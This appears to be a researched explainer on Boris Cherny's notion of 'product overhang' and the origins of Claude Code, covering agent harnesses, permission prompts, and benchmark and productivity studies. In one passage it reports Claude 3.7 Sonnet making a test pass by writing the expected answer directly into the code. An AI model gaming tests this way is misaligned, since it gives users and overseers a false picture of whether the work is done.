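# Boris Cherny on "product overhang": what models can do that products do not let them do

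## What is "product overhang", and where has Boris Cherny described it?

Product overhang is Boris Cherny's name for the gap between what an AI model can do and what existing products let it do. Cherny is an engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He joined in September 2024 and built Claude Code, a program that lets Claude write software and operate a computer, while working in a small group called the Labs team. Claude Code is his main example of product overhang. He argues that the Claude model of late 2024 could already do more than complete lines of code, but that nobody had yet built a product that let it do so.

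### Models, tools and harnesses

A language model such as Claude takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or start a program by itself. To make it useful, a company writes an ordinary program, called a harness, that passes the user's request to the model and displays what comes back. The harness usually puts a system prompt before the request, containing standing instructions that the user does not write and often never sees. It can also offer the model tools, which are actions the harness performs when the model's output calls for them, such as running a command or editing a file.

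Tools turn a single exchange into a loop. The model outputs a tool request, and the harness performs the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model then outputs another request or its answer. An agent is a model that pursues a goal this way, choosing each step after reading the result of the last one. In Versolexis's transcript of his February 2026 conversation on Lenny's Podcast, Cherny defines an agent more briefly, as a large language model that can use tools.

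The same model can look very different from one product to the next. Suppose a programmer wants to know which files in a project still contain an old web address. In a plain chat window, the model can explain how to search for it or look through whatever the programmer pastes in. With a tool for running commands, the same model can do the search and list the files, without any retraining.

Most coding products of 2024 were near the chat-window end of that range. In Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* (May 2026), Cherny told the journalist Casey Newton that he remembered them all as IDEs (integrated development environments, the editors in which programmers write and test code) or extensions to IDEs. The typical feature was completion, in which the programmer started a line and the model finished it. Huxiu's editors, in *对话Claude Code之父* (2026), a Chinese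 translation of a later talk by Cherny, also mention question-and-answer chat. They write that models could already produce whole functions and files, but products usually let them only make suggestions inside the editor. Few products let a model read through a codebase, change files or use the terminal, the window in which a programmer types commands to the computer.

### The definition

Cherny gave Newton the clearest definition on record. Product overhang, he said, is when the model is "totally capable of doing" something but "no one has built the product that lets the model do it".

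Under that definition, the trained model must already have the ability, and the missing piece must be a product. If the model needs more training before it can do the task, there is no product overhang. The idea therefore depends on a claim about latent capability, meaning something a trained model can already do that nobody has yet got it to show. Such claims are hard to test before someone builds the product, because an ability that nobody has drawn out looks much like one the model doesn't have.

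Cherny's answer to Newton also contains a tension. Just before defining the term, he said that the products of 2024 took the form they did because the model was not very good yet, and that fancy autocomplete was the best it could do. Taken literally, this means the products were not holding the model back. The two remarks are consistent if the model was poor at writing long stretches of code but better at something completion products did not let it do, such as choosing and running commands. Cherny probably meant this, though he did not say so explicitly.

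### The record, February to July 2026

Cherny's earliest known public uses of the phrase date from February 2026. One is a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, in a thread titled *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*. Users were unhappy that Claude Code had stopped naming the files Claude read and now showed a line such as "Read 3 files". Cherny replied that building on a language model is hard because the model keeps changing underneath the product. He wrote that there is always a feeling that "the model is outpacing what any given product is able ...", and added "product overhang" in parentheses.

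Claude Code had once closed the gap between model and product, but here it has fallen behind the model itself. Cherny wrote that when Claude Code was released, Claude could run unattended for less than 30 seconds. A year later it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and it called more tools than a terminal could comfortably show, given its single font size and sometimes slow rendering. The users also had a point. One wrote that seeing the file names had made it possible to interrupt Claude and supply missing context. A display that suits a more capable model can give the person supervising it less information, and Cherny conceded that the team had "missed the mark" for some users.

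In the same month, Cherny told the origin story on the Light Cone, a podcast from the startup investor Y Combinator. In Versolexis's transcript, he recalls that Anthropic thought it might be time for some kind of coding product, since the model seemed ready and no one had built anything that used its ability. He described an "insane feeling of product overhang" and said it had been even crazier in 2024.

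This adds a motive, though the word "seemed" marks it as a suspicion. The team did not know what to build, nobody had asked for a terminal program, and Cherny had not yet used Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to the model. By his account, the suspicion came before the prototype, so it can count as a prediction. But he told the story publicly only after Claude Code had succeeded, and people tend to remember the hunches that turned out to be right.

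By May, in the Platformer interview, Cherny had turned the hunch into a general claim. "It's still the same feeling today," he said: the model can do all these things, and no product lets it. He did not list the things, so the claim is hard to check. His closest example came later in the interview, when he described using Cowork, another Anthropic product, to book eight flights and five hotels. Cowork had usually done such jobs acceptably, and this time its only mistake was one hotel far over budget. But Cherny told the story to illustrate the need to recalibrate with each new model, so it seems at least as much an example of a better model improving an existing product as of an ability that no product lets the model use.

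Cherny made the July 2026 statement at Startup School, Y Combinator's event for founders, where Diana Hu interviewed him the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 5. Hu asked about a phrase she had heard him use, "unhobbling Claude". In Huxiu's translation, Cherny explains that researchers speak of hobbling when a model is already doing something and people get in its way. Unhobbling means removing such restrictions.

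In the Light Cone story, nobody had built the product, whereas in the Startup School version, the products exist and are part of the problem. Envisioning's *Product Overhang* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, argues in English that most AI products of any model generation obstruct abilities that the model already has. A chat-only interface prevents a capable model from writing files, and read-only access prevents it from editing them. Unnecessary instructions can also obstruct a model's abilities, and Anthropic had just deleted 80% of Claude Code's system prompt.

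Envisioning also counts tasks that nobody attempts because earlier models failed at them. Its example is Opus 5's rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in a different programming language, which took 11 days and one prompt plus some steering. This stretches the definition a good deal, because if the right product already exists and users haven't thought to ask, their expectations are out of date, and a new product may not help.

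The two February statements came about five months before the Opus 5 launch, to which the same entry ties the term. The design attitude behind the term is older. In September 2025, *How Claude Code is built* (Orosz, 2025) reported on interviews with Cherny and two colleagues and described Claude Code as a lightweight shell on top of a model that does almost all the work. Cherny may well have been talking about product overhang inside Anthropic by then, or in 2024, but February 2026 is the earliest dated use.

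### Which Claude model he means

Cherny names Sonnet 3.5 in the Hacker News comment, on the Light Cone and in the Platformer interview, but Orosz writes that Cherny built his first prototypes with "Claude 3.6". Anthropic never released a model under that name. It released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and an improved version under the same name in October 2024, so users started calling the October version 3.6. The accounts are compatible because "Sonnet 3.5" can refer to either version.

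It is less clear which version first showed the surprising ability. On the Light Cone, Cherny dates the start of Claude Code to September 2024, and Orosz likewise puts the first prototype about two months before a November release to Anthropic's staff. If so, the earliest experiments used either the June version or an unreleased copy of the October one. On Lenny's Podcast, however, Cherny says he spent a month on miscellaneous prototypes and then a month on post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves) before starting what became Claude Code. That would put the start closer to November, when the October version was already out. The mismatch probably comes from imperfect memory of a busy autumn, and the argument does not depend on which date is right.

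Cherny does not make the overhang claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a separate model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. The first outside users got both at once, so they could easily have credited the new harness with what the new model did, or the reverse. Even when Cherny writes about the public release in his Hacker News comment, he names Sonnet 3.5. Either his wording is loose or he was thinking of the model he had used internally for months.

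### Other overhangs, unhobbling and latent demand

AI researchers were using the word "overhang" long before Cherny. A compute overhang, which does not involve products, exists when the world has more computing power than current AI methods exploit, so that a better method could bring a sudden jump in ability. Capability overhang is much closer to product overhang. It refers to abilities that models have but people have not yet discovered or used. The reason could be a poor prompt, a weak test, a missing tool or habit. Product overhang is best understood as the part of capability overhang that a better product would remove.

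Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used "unhobbling" earlier, in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, for changes that turn a model's raw ability into useful work. Aschenbrenner treated it as a driver of AI progress alongside more computing power and more efficient algorithms. That use of the term covers tools and harnesses, but also further training, such as training on human feedback. Cherny's argument is narrower and concerns what people can gain by changing the product without changing the model.

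On both podcasts, Cherny advises startup founders to build for the model of six months from now. This differs from product overhang because it concerns tasks that today's model does badly and a later one should do well. Claude Code drew on both ideas, since Cherny thought the model was ready for some kind of coding product and also expected it to become much better at writing code.

Cherny also describes latent demand, which he calls the most important principle in product design. On Lenny's Podcast he explains it as learning from people who use a product for something its makers never intended. His usual example is Facebook, which built Marketplace after finding that 40% of posts in groups were about buying and selling. People used Claude Code to analyse a genome and to recover wedding photos from a corrupted hard drive, and a data scientist at Anthropic worked out how to run database analysis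 in it. These uses led Anthropic to build a product for work other than coding. On the Light Cone Cherny gives a smaller example. Users had begun writing files of notes for the model to read, and the team turned the habit into a feature called CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project.

In all these cases, the evidence is what users do. Latent demand and product overhang can each exist without the other, because people can want things that no model can deliver, and a model can have abilities that no user has thought to want. Cherny connects the two in the Lenny's Podcast episode, where, according to Versolexis's transcript, he describes a "second dimension" to latent demand, which is to look at what the model is trying to do and make that easier. He says many developers were putting the model in a box, using it as one component with one fixed job. The Claude Code team instead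 kept the scaffolding (the parts of a harness that steer the model or make up for its weaknesses) to a minimum, gave the model tools, and let it decide which ones to run and in what order.

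## How did Claude Code let the model do more?

Cherny started with a chat program rather than an agent, because in the autumn of 2024 he thought AI products were chat programs.

### The prototype

An internal research tool at Anthropic called Clyde had already surprised Cherny. In *Building Claude Code with Boris Cherny* (Orosz, 2026), a podcast interview, he recalls that a colleague rejected his first code change because he had written it by hand, and pointed him to Clyde. The tool took about 40 seconds to start and Cherny needed half a day to learn its options, but it then produced a working change in one go. Until then he had only used editors that completed lines.

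Cherny wrote the chat program to learn Anthropic's API. It sent whatever he typed to Claude and printed the reply, and it ran in a terminal so that he didn't have to design an interface. The API also let a program offer the model tools. Cherny doubted that this would be useful but wanted to see what it did. He says on Lightcone (2026) that he took the example tool from Anthropic's documentation and translated it from Python into TypeScript. The tool ran commands in bash, a program that carries out typed commands on Mac and Linux computers.

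Cherny asked the model to read a file, and it used `cat`, a command that prints a file's contents. Then he asked what music he was listening to. The model looked up the song in his music player by writing a few lines of AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling Mac applications. He told Platformer that he doesn't know AppleScript and would not have thought of writing code to answer the question.

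Cherny gave the model one very general tool and asked it a question that did not mention the tool. The model wrote a command that used the tool to answer the question. His summary, that the model "just wants to use tools", is broader than what he saw.

Earlier accounts put the events in a different order. In Latent Space's *Claude Code: Anthropic's Agent in Your Terminal* (2025), an interview with Cherny and Cat Wu, Claude Code's product manager, the music experiment comes first, and Cherny gives the model access to the terminal later. In Orosz's 2025 article, too, the prototype used AppleScript before a conversation with Wu gave Cherny the idea of letting it do more in the terminal. The order matters somewhat because if the program could run only AppleScript at that stage, Cherny had already picked the method and the model just had to write the script, whereas if it had bash, the model picked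 the method too. Cherny told Platformer that there were a couple of versions of the experiment, so both accounts may be right. He posted a video of one in Anthropic's Slack, where it got two reactions.

### One question, step by step

With a bash tool and a permission check, the music question goes through the agent loop like this:

1. The harness sends the model the question, along with a description of the bash tool.
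2. The model outputs a request to run a command. Cherny's accounts don't give the exact one, but `osascript -e 'tell application "Music" to get name of current track'` would do the job on a Mac.
3. The harness shows the user the command and asks whether to run it.
4. If the user agrees, the harness runs the command and collects whatever the computer prints, which could be a song title or an error message.
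5. The harness adds that output to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.
6. The model outputs an answer, which ends the loop, or another command. If the user turns out to be playing music in Spotify, the next command might query Spotify instead.

Cherny's descriptions of his very first experiments don't mention step 3, but he says the first version he released inside Anthropic had it.

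If Cherny had put the same question to Claude in a chat window, the model would have known just as much AppleScript, but the best it could have done was reply with a script and instructions for running it. Cherny could then have done steps 4 and 5 by hand, pasting the script into a terminal, copying the result back into the chat, and repeating this if there was an error. Anthropic draws the same contrast in its glossary, which describes chat assistants as returning text "you must apply yourself".

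A line-completion product would have helped even less. It might have finished a line of AppleScript if Cherny had started typing one, but he didn't know that AppleScript was the way to answer the question.

The bash tool added the ability to run the command and return the output. The model needed both because it could not have learned from training which song was playing on Cherny's laptop that day. Adding the tool also took little work. Cherny used the same public API as Anthropic's customers and copied the tool from a page they could all read, which fits his claim that the missing piece was a product and not a better model.

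### The same loop on a coding task

Programming suits this loop because a computer can check much of the work. Anthropic's guide for developers gives the example of a request to fix the failing tests in `auth.ts`, a file of login code. The model asks to run the tests, and the output shows three failures. It reads the file and its tests, then edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then outputs a short report with no tool request, which ends the loop.

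If one test had still failed, the new error message would have gone back to the model, which could have tried another edit. The loop can run for any number of turns unless someone sets a limit. With a limit of two, this run would have stopped before the edit.

Cherny told Latent Space that he gave Claude Code a picture of a web page design and asked it to build the page. The first attempt was "a little bit crummy". He then told it to view its work through Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a web browser, and to keep adjusting the page until it looked like the picture. The page matched after three or four rounds. Cherny said this had all been manual work before.

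The loop depends heavily on the test, though. In the same interview, Cherny described asking the model to make a test pass and finding, five minutes later, that it had written the expected answer directly into the code, so the test passed without the program getting any better. Wu said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model at the time, was very persistent but sometimes took a goal too literally. Running the tests doesn't help much with that problem, because the test result itself is misleading.

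### Finding the right files

In a large codebase, the model first has to find the relevant code, and the team's solution changed as they experimented. Early versions of Claude Code used retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In RAG, a program splits the code into pieces, converts each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the lists in an index. When the user asks a question, the program finds the pieces closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model.

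Cherny told Latent Space that this worked pretty well, but "agentic search" beat everything else his team tried by a lot. With agentic search, the model selects what is relevant instead of the program. It can run ordinary search commands as many times as the task requires, using glob to find files by name and grep to find text inside them. For example, it might search for "login", open two of the results, and then search for an unfamiliar function name that appears in one of them.

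Asked which benchmark showed this, Cherny said it was mostly "vibes", with some internal benchmarks, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. His other reasons concern the index that RAG relies on. The index goes out of date as soon as someone edits the code, and in Orosz's podcast he gives the example of a new function that RAG can't find because the program hasn't indexed it yet. The index is also a sensitive copy of a company's code that somebody has to store and protect. Agentic search avoids both problems, but it is slower and uses more tokens (the units of text that models process and customers pay for).

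The idea came partly from Cherny's previous job at Instagram, where the editor feature for jumping to a function's definition was often broken, so engineers searched for the function's name followed by an opening bracket instead. He found this worked for the model too.

### Why the harness was so thin

Cherny chose the terminal because it took little work to build for. He kept it because the team did not yet know what the best interface would be and wanted people to experience the model as directly as possible, according to AI Engineer's (2025) summary of a conference talk he gave. On Lightcone he also says that the model was improving so fast that the team could not think of an interface that would still be relevant in six months.

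The terminal also had an advantage that Cherny doesn't seem to have planned. Programmers have spent decades writing tools that take typed commands and print text, so a language model can use them. With one bash tool, the model could use all those installed on the computer. The alternative was to write a separate tool for every action, or a fixed workflow such as "find the file, propose a change, show it to the user". A fixed workflow would have worked only for the tasks its designer anticipated, and nobody at Anthropic had anticipated the music question. The second tool Cherny added, for editing files, was nearly as general as bash.

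The team kept the rest of the program small too. To shorten conversations that had grown too long for the model, for example, they tried rewriting old tool requests and cutting old messages, but ended up just asking Claude for a summary. Cherny argues that extra scaffolding might improve performance by 10 or 20%, but the next model then wipes out the gain. Those numbers are his rough impression, and they would vary a lot by task.

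Claude Code has grown since. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that it had the most sophisticated system of the group for coordinating multiple agents. The original product was a thin harness around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the early results are better evidence of what the model itself could do than today's results would be.

### Permissions

According to Orosz's 2025 article, the team ran Claude Code directly on the user's computer because that was simpler than using a virtual machine, a simulated computer where a bad command can't reach the user's own files. This means mistakes can affect the user's real files. Cherny's example to Latent Space was `rm -rf /`, a command to delete everything on the machine. He said that Anthropic trains the model not to do this, but that its behaviour is not fully predictable, so he still wanted a person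 to approve commands.

Anthropic's own safety teams objected more strongly. In the 2026 podcast, Cherny recalls them arguing that letting a model run bash commands was unsafe, that the problem couldn't be solved, and that Anthropic therefore couldn't launch the product. He and Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder who had started the Labs team, settled on permission prompts. If the program can't determine that a command is safe, it prompts the user, who can allow the command once or from then on.

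People at Cherny's own company had thought about letting a model run commands and had a serious reason not to. This complicates the product overhang story a little, because Cherny usually says that nobody had built the product, which makes it sound as if nobody had thought of it. Some of the gap between models and products in 2024 was probably due to caution, and closing it required both a bash tool and a way to manage the risk.

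*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the features of deployed agents, describes Claude Code as read-only by default. It needs approval to edit files, run commands or read files outside the folder where it started. Users can approve certain commands in advance, but it is hard to tell which ones are harmless. The `find` command searches for files, but one of its options runs other programs, so a rule that always allows `find` also allows those programs to run. When a user refuses a request, the harness returns the refusal to the model as the tool's result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it can't continue.

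This assumes that people read the prompts. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Wu remembers reading every one extremely carefully in the days of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and often refusing because the model hadn't checked some file. Anthropic has since automated most of this supervision. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a mode, now the default for terminal users, in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones.

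### Early use inside Anthropic

Cherny gave the prototype to his team about two days after building it. The next day he found Robert, the engineer who sat opposite him, using it to write code, and told him it wasn't ready.

At first, Claude Code mainly let the model operate a computer, and most early use did not involve writing code. Cherny used it for git, which tracks versions of a codebase, and others used it to operate Kubernetes, which runs software across many servers. Both involve commands that are easy to forget and quick to check. Cherny thinks the first real coding use was unit tests, which are small programs that each check one piece of code. He says the model was still pretty bad at them, but a poor test does less damage than a poor feature. Good programming came later. Even at the public release in February 2025, Claude Code wrote only perhaps 10% of his code.

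Anthropic's engineers still adopted Claude Code quickly. According to Orosz's 2025 article, the team released an internal version in November 2024, and about 20% of the engineering team used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw the usage chart at the launch review and asked whether Cherny was forcing engineers to use it. Cherny answered that he had only posted about it and people had told each other. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) also reports the exchange.

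These figures are good evidence that engineers at one AI company wanted the product, but they probably overstate how fast engineers elsewhere would have adopted it. Anthropic's staff are unusually interested in what Claude can do, they could talk in person to the engineer who built the tool, and they used it for free, while outside users in 2025 were paying about $6 a day on average. The figures also don't show how much each person used it, and some people who tried it in the first five days were probably just curious. Cherny says the chart kept climbing, which suggests that novelty wasn't the only reason people used it, but he has not given figures for the following weeks.

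The figures also don't measure the quality of the work. An engineer who tried Claude Code once and threw away the result would count the same as one who relied on it all day. Months after the public release, the team still had no measure of productivity that satisfied them. Cherny told Latent Space that counting lines of code "isn't terrible", mainly because it is hard to find anything better. Wu wanted to track how quickly engineers finished features, and how many features they would not otherwise have built. In September 2025, Orosz reported that pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer had risen 67% while Anthropic doubled its number of engineers, but that figure also measures volume.

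## Was the ability already in Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet?

Cherny's claim that a capable model existed before there was a product to make use of it is hard to reconcile with how little of his code Claude Code wrote at first. On Lightcone he says it wrote 10% of his code at its release because it "wasn't very good at it". In the Versolexis transcript of Lenny's Podcast he gives 20% for the same month and 30% for May, when he still used Cursor, a rival code editor, for most of his code. The share reached 100% only in November. These are recollections, so the difference between 10% and 20% doesn't mean much.

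His figure of 30 seconds for an unattended run supports the same conclusion, as does his advice to build for the model that will exist in six months. He admits the advice is odd, since customers don't want a product that doesn't work yet. But he thinks a company that fits its product to today's model will lose to one that builds for the next. If Claude Code was built this way, the product was ahead of the model in late 2024, which is the reverse of an overhang.

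All this is consistent with the 2024 model being good at using tools but not yet at long coding work. If so, it should have done well in any harness that gave it tools, and long coding work should have improved mainly when the model changed.

### A simple measure

Let S(m,h) be the success rate of model m in harness h on a fixed set of tasks. The overhang of a model is then the best success rate anyone has found for it, minus its success rate in the existing product:

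$$\text{overhang}(m) = \max_h S(m,h) - S(m,h_{\text{existing}})$$

Nobody can try every harness, so the result is a minimum, apart from noise in the scores. It also depends on the choice of tasks and existing product.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Old product | New product |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 45% |
| New model | 25% | 70% |

The old model has an overhang of 25 points, and the new model has an overhang of 45. Someone who tested the new model only in the old product would see a gain of 5 points and miss most of the improvement.

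Moving from the old model in the old harness to the new model in the new harness adds 50 points. If the harness changes first, it adds 25 points (20% to 45%) and the model then adds another 25 (45% to 70%). If the model changes first, it adds 5 points (20% to 25%) and the harness then adds 45 (25% to 70%). The harness adds more with the new model than with the old one, so how much of Claude Code's success was due to the harness depends on which model is in it.

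### Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet with simple tools

The best evidence on the 2024 model comes from SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report or request, and hidden tests check its fix. Anthropic gave the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a prompt, a bash tool and a file-editing tool, and let it work until it stopped or ran out of context. It solved 49%; the previous best for any system was 45%. The June version had scored 33.4%, according to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the two models.

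Around the time Cherny was building his prototype, the model could already fix about half of these problems with nearly the same two tools. Fixing them is coding, and far more than fancy autocomplete, so the distinction between tool use and coding is too sharp.

A 49% success rate can still feel poor in daily use. The model could not see the tests used to grade its fixes, and Anthropic found that it often judged failed fixes to be successful, so a programmer would have had to check every one. The 30-second figure can't be a hard limit, though, because Anthropic reports that many successful runs took hundreds of turns. Cherny was probably describing typical runs on his own work, which was less clearly specified.

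Towards AI reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% without its extended thinking mode. On a subset of 489 tasks, it scored 63.7%, and 70.3% when Anthropic added a scaffold that used more compute to make several attempts in parallel and rank them. *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* reports that Augment Code, an outside company, reached 65.4% by having OpenAI's o1 model combine the results. Augment Code also had to work out what Anthropic's unpublished "planning" tool did. Anthropic had therefore changed the harness a little between 3.5 and 3.7, and some of the gain may not have come from the model.

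Cherny estimates that scaffolding adds 10 or 20% and that the next model then wipes out the gain. Here the expensive scaffold added 6.6 points, or about 10% in relative terms, to reach 70.3%. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026) lists the next score as 72.7%, from the Claude 4 generation, which Anthropic released three months later. That model passed 70.3% without the parallel attempts. These results fit Cherny's estimate well, though they come from one benchmark and Anthropic produced the scores.

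### Did use rise with Claude 4?

Cherny says Claude Code was not an immediate hit outside Anthropic and that its growth first accelerated sharply with Opus 4 in May 2025. *Boris Cherny on Claude Code* (2026), a summary of the Lenny's Podcast interview, attributes the slow start to a model that wasn't yet capable enough. This supports the idea that the product came out before there was a model good enough for it.

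The evidence for it is thin. Cherny gives no usage figures for May, and Anthropic changed the product at the same time, taking Claude Code out of preview and adding extensions for popular code editors. He also says that people needed many months to understand what the product was, so usage could have risen late even without a new model. Claude was writing only about 30% of his own code by May. The bigger change for him came in November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and he recalls friends telling him at the end of that month that something had changed.

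### Same model, different harness

Experiments that keep the model fixed are a better guide to what a harness contributes. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), an early example now mainly of historical interest, tested GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks in three setups. The model solved 2.67% when a search program picked the files and it wrote a fix in one go. With a Linux shell and a loop, it solved 11%, or 7.33% without a worked example in the prompt. With commands designed for a language model, it solved 18%.

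The details of the tools mattered a lot. The success rate fell to 10.3% without the special editing command. It was 12% with a search tool that showed results one at a time, as text editors made for people do. That was lower than the 15.7% with no search tool, because the model tended to page through every result.

More recent work finds much smaller differences between harnesses. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, compared Claude Code with ReAct, its own very simple loop, using Opus 4.5. It measured time horizon, which is roughly how long humans need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of random resamplings of the data, about what you would expect if the two performed equally well. METR also mentions trying Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025 and seeing no major improvement over its own harnesses. That test is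 the most direct check on one of the two models in question, though METR gives no numbers for it.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, added a control that earlier studies lacked by rerunning the same model in the same harness. They put seven models into Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning. Switching model changed 26%. On the larger set of easier tasks, most harness differences were within 5 points.

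They also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code. It solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release. With bash and no file-editing tools, it solved 36 and 37. A year of work on the harness made no detectable difference to what the model could solve, which fits Cherny's view that the product should stay thin.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports similar results for three other models. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the task itself 32%. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found success rates within 8 points of each other across three harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

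These studies compare agents with one another, since every harness in them let the model run commands and read the results. They don't show that products hardly matter, because Cherny's claim is about the difference between an agent and an editor that completes lines. The nearest evidence on that is in the SWE-agent paper, where an older model's score rose from 2.67% to 11%. A direct test would run Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same tasks in a 2024 completion product and in Claude Code, but nobody seems to have published one.

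Some harness effects are much larger. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens of context and changed how the harness shortened old tool results and responded to stalled work. The number of tasks fully solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a public leaderboard of agents and found that the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did, after allowing for cost and benchmark. Their baseline was a single general-purpose harness, and a weaker baseline makes every alternative look better.

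The most striking case comes from *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, from December 2025. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark team's harness and 78% in Claude Code. The older Opus 4.1 did worse in Claude Code, scoring almost 10 points below the 51% it got in the team's harness.

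Compared with Opus 4.1 in the team's harness, switching only the model to Opus 4.5 lowered the score by 9 points and switching only the harness lowered it by about as much, but switching both raised it by 27. The two drops could be noise, because the benchmark has only about 45 tasks, and Liu and Han calculate that a test of 45 coding tasks detects even a 13-point difference only half the time. The 36-point gap between Opus 4.5's scores in the two harnesses is too large to be noise.

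Cherny's 10–20% is a fair guess for the gain from adding scaffolding to an agent that already works, though it may be too high on recent coding tests. It is far too low for the gain from first giving a model tools or from replacing a harness that suits the model badly. CORE-Bench is a counterexample to the second half of his rule, because the choice of harness mattered more with the newer model.

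### Coding agents before Claude Code

Several coding agents came out before Claude Code's public release in February 2025, although Cherny says no one had built a product that used the model's ability. Aider, an open-source program that edits code from the terminal, dates from 2023. Cognition announced Devin, an agent with its own shell, editor and browser, in March 2024 and opened it to paying customers that December. Cline appeared under the name Claude Dev in July 2024, two months before Cherny joined Anthropic. Its design was close to Claude Code's. It let Claude 3.5 Sonnet edit files and run terminal commands inside a code editor, with the user approving each step.

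The open-source agent OpenHands was also running Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the end of 2024. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024) found that OpenHands had kept the prompt from Anthropic's own benchmark agent and added a system message. Cherny told Lenny's Podcast that speed was his team's only early advantage in a "very crowded market". Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, more carefully called Claude Code "our first agentic coding tool".

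So the claim is wrong if taken literally, but it is true that the products most programmers used in 2024 didn't let the model work this way. The size of the overhang depends on which product is the baseline. It was probably large compared with a completion product, but it may have been close to zero compared with Cline, which already gave the same model much the same tools.

The earlier agents also support Cherny's case in one respect. If several teams with different harnesses got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to do this kind of work, the ability must have been in the model and did not depend on Claude Code.

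### The trial that found developers slower

METR's randomised trial raises a different doubt, about whether these models were of much practical use to experts at all. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19% longer with AI, though with so few people the true slowdown could have been as small as 2%. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

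The developers worked on mature projects that they had known for five years on average, and mainly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. These are the same models in a different product, so the trial can't show what Claude Code would have done. But Cursor had an agent mode by then, so the developers weren't limited to autocomplete.

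A model that can use tools can still slow down a developer who knows the codebase well, if writing requests and checking answers takes more time than the model saves. But the slowdown does count against any claim that these models only needed a better product to be good at serious programming, and it fits Cherny's memory of writing most of his own code in early 2025. The developers in the trial also misjudged their own speed by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be cautious about what people at Anthropic felt at the time. The announcement of Claude Code, for example, said that in early testing it had completed, in one pass, tasks that would normally take over 45 minutes by hand.

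METR began a larger experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI. This probably excluded some of the people who gain most from it. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates an overall speedup of 6%. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change (quoted by Birchtree).

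### Did training create the ability?

Cherny said on Lenny's Podcast that Anthropic had long planned to make its models good at coding, then at using tools, then at using computers. In June 2024, before he arrived, Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet and reported that it scored 64% on an internal test of agentic coding, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus.

This is compatible with product overhang, which doesn't depend on how the model acquired the ability. But it makes "latent capability" a poor description of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's coding, because Anthropic's researchers had already got the model to show it. The music question surprised Cherny, but it might have surprised the people who trained the model less. Part of the gap in 2024 seems to have been between what Anthropic's researchers had measured and what its products offered.

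The ability is harder to separate from the product in later models. Claude Code was at most a prototype when Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it can hardly have shaped that model. But at the public launch, Anthropic said it wanted to learn from how developers used Claude Code to improve future models. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic may now train Claude inside Claude Code, though their data can't show this. The CORE-Bench team suggests similar tuning as one possible reason for the result with Opus 4.5. Another is that the detailed instructions in the team's own harness had begun to hinder a better model.

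Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another. If something similar has happened with Claude, a low score in another company's harness may partly reflect Anthropic's training of the model on a different one, and that company could not close the gap by removing restrictions from its product.

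## What does the idea imply for how AI companies find out what their models can do?

Cherny thinks that even the company that trains a model learns much of what it can do only afterwards. In Huxiu's translation of the Startup School talk, he says that Anthropic tries to teach each model many things, most of these attempts fail, and the finished model sometimes has skills nobody taught it. His example is drawing. *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter*, an AI Corner newsletter article that quotes the talk in English, reports him saying that Opus 5 can draw portraits and landscapes using OpenCV, an image-processing library, although "we didn't train the model to draw".

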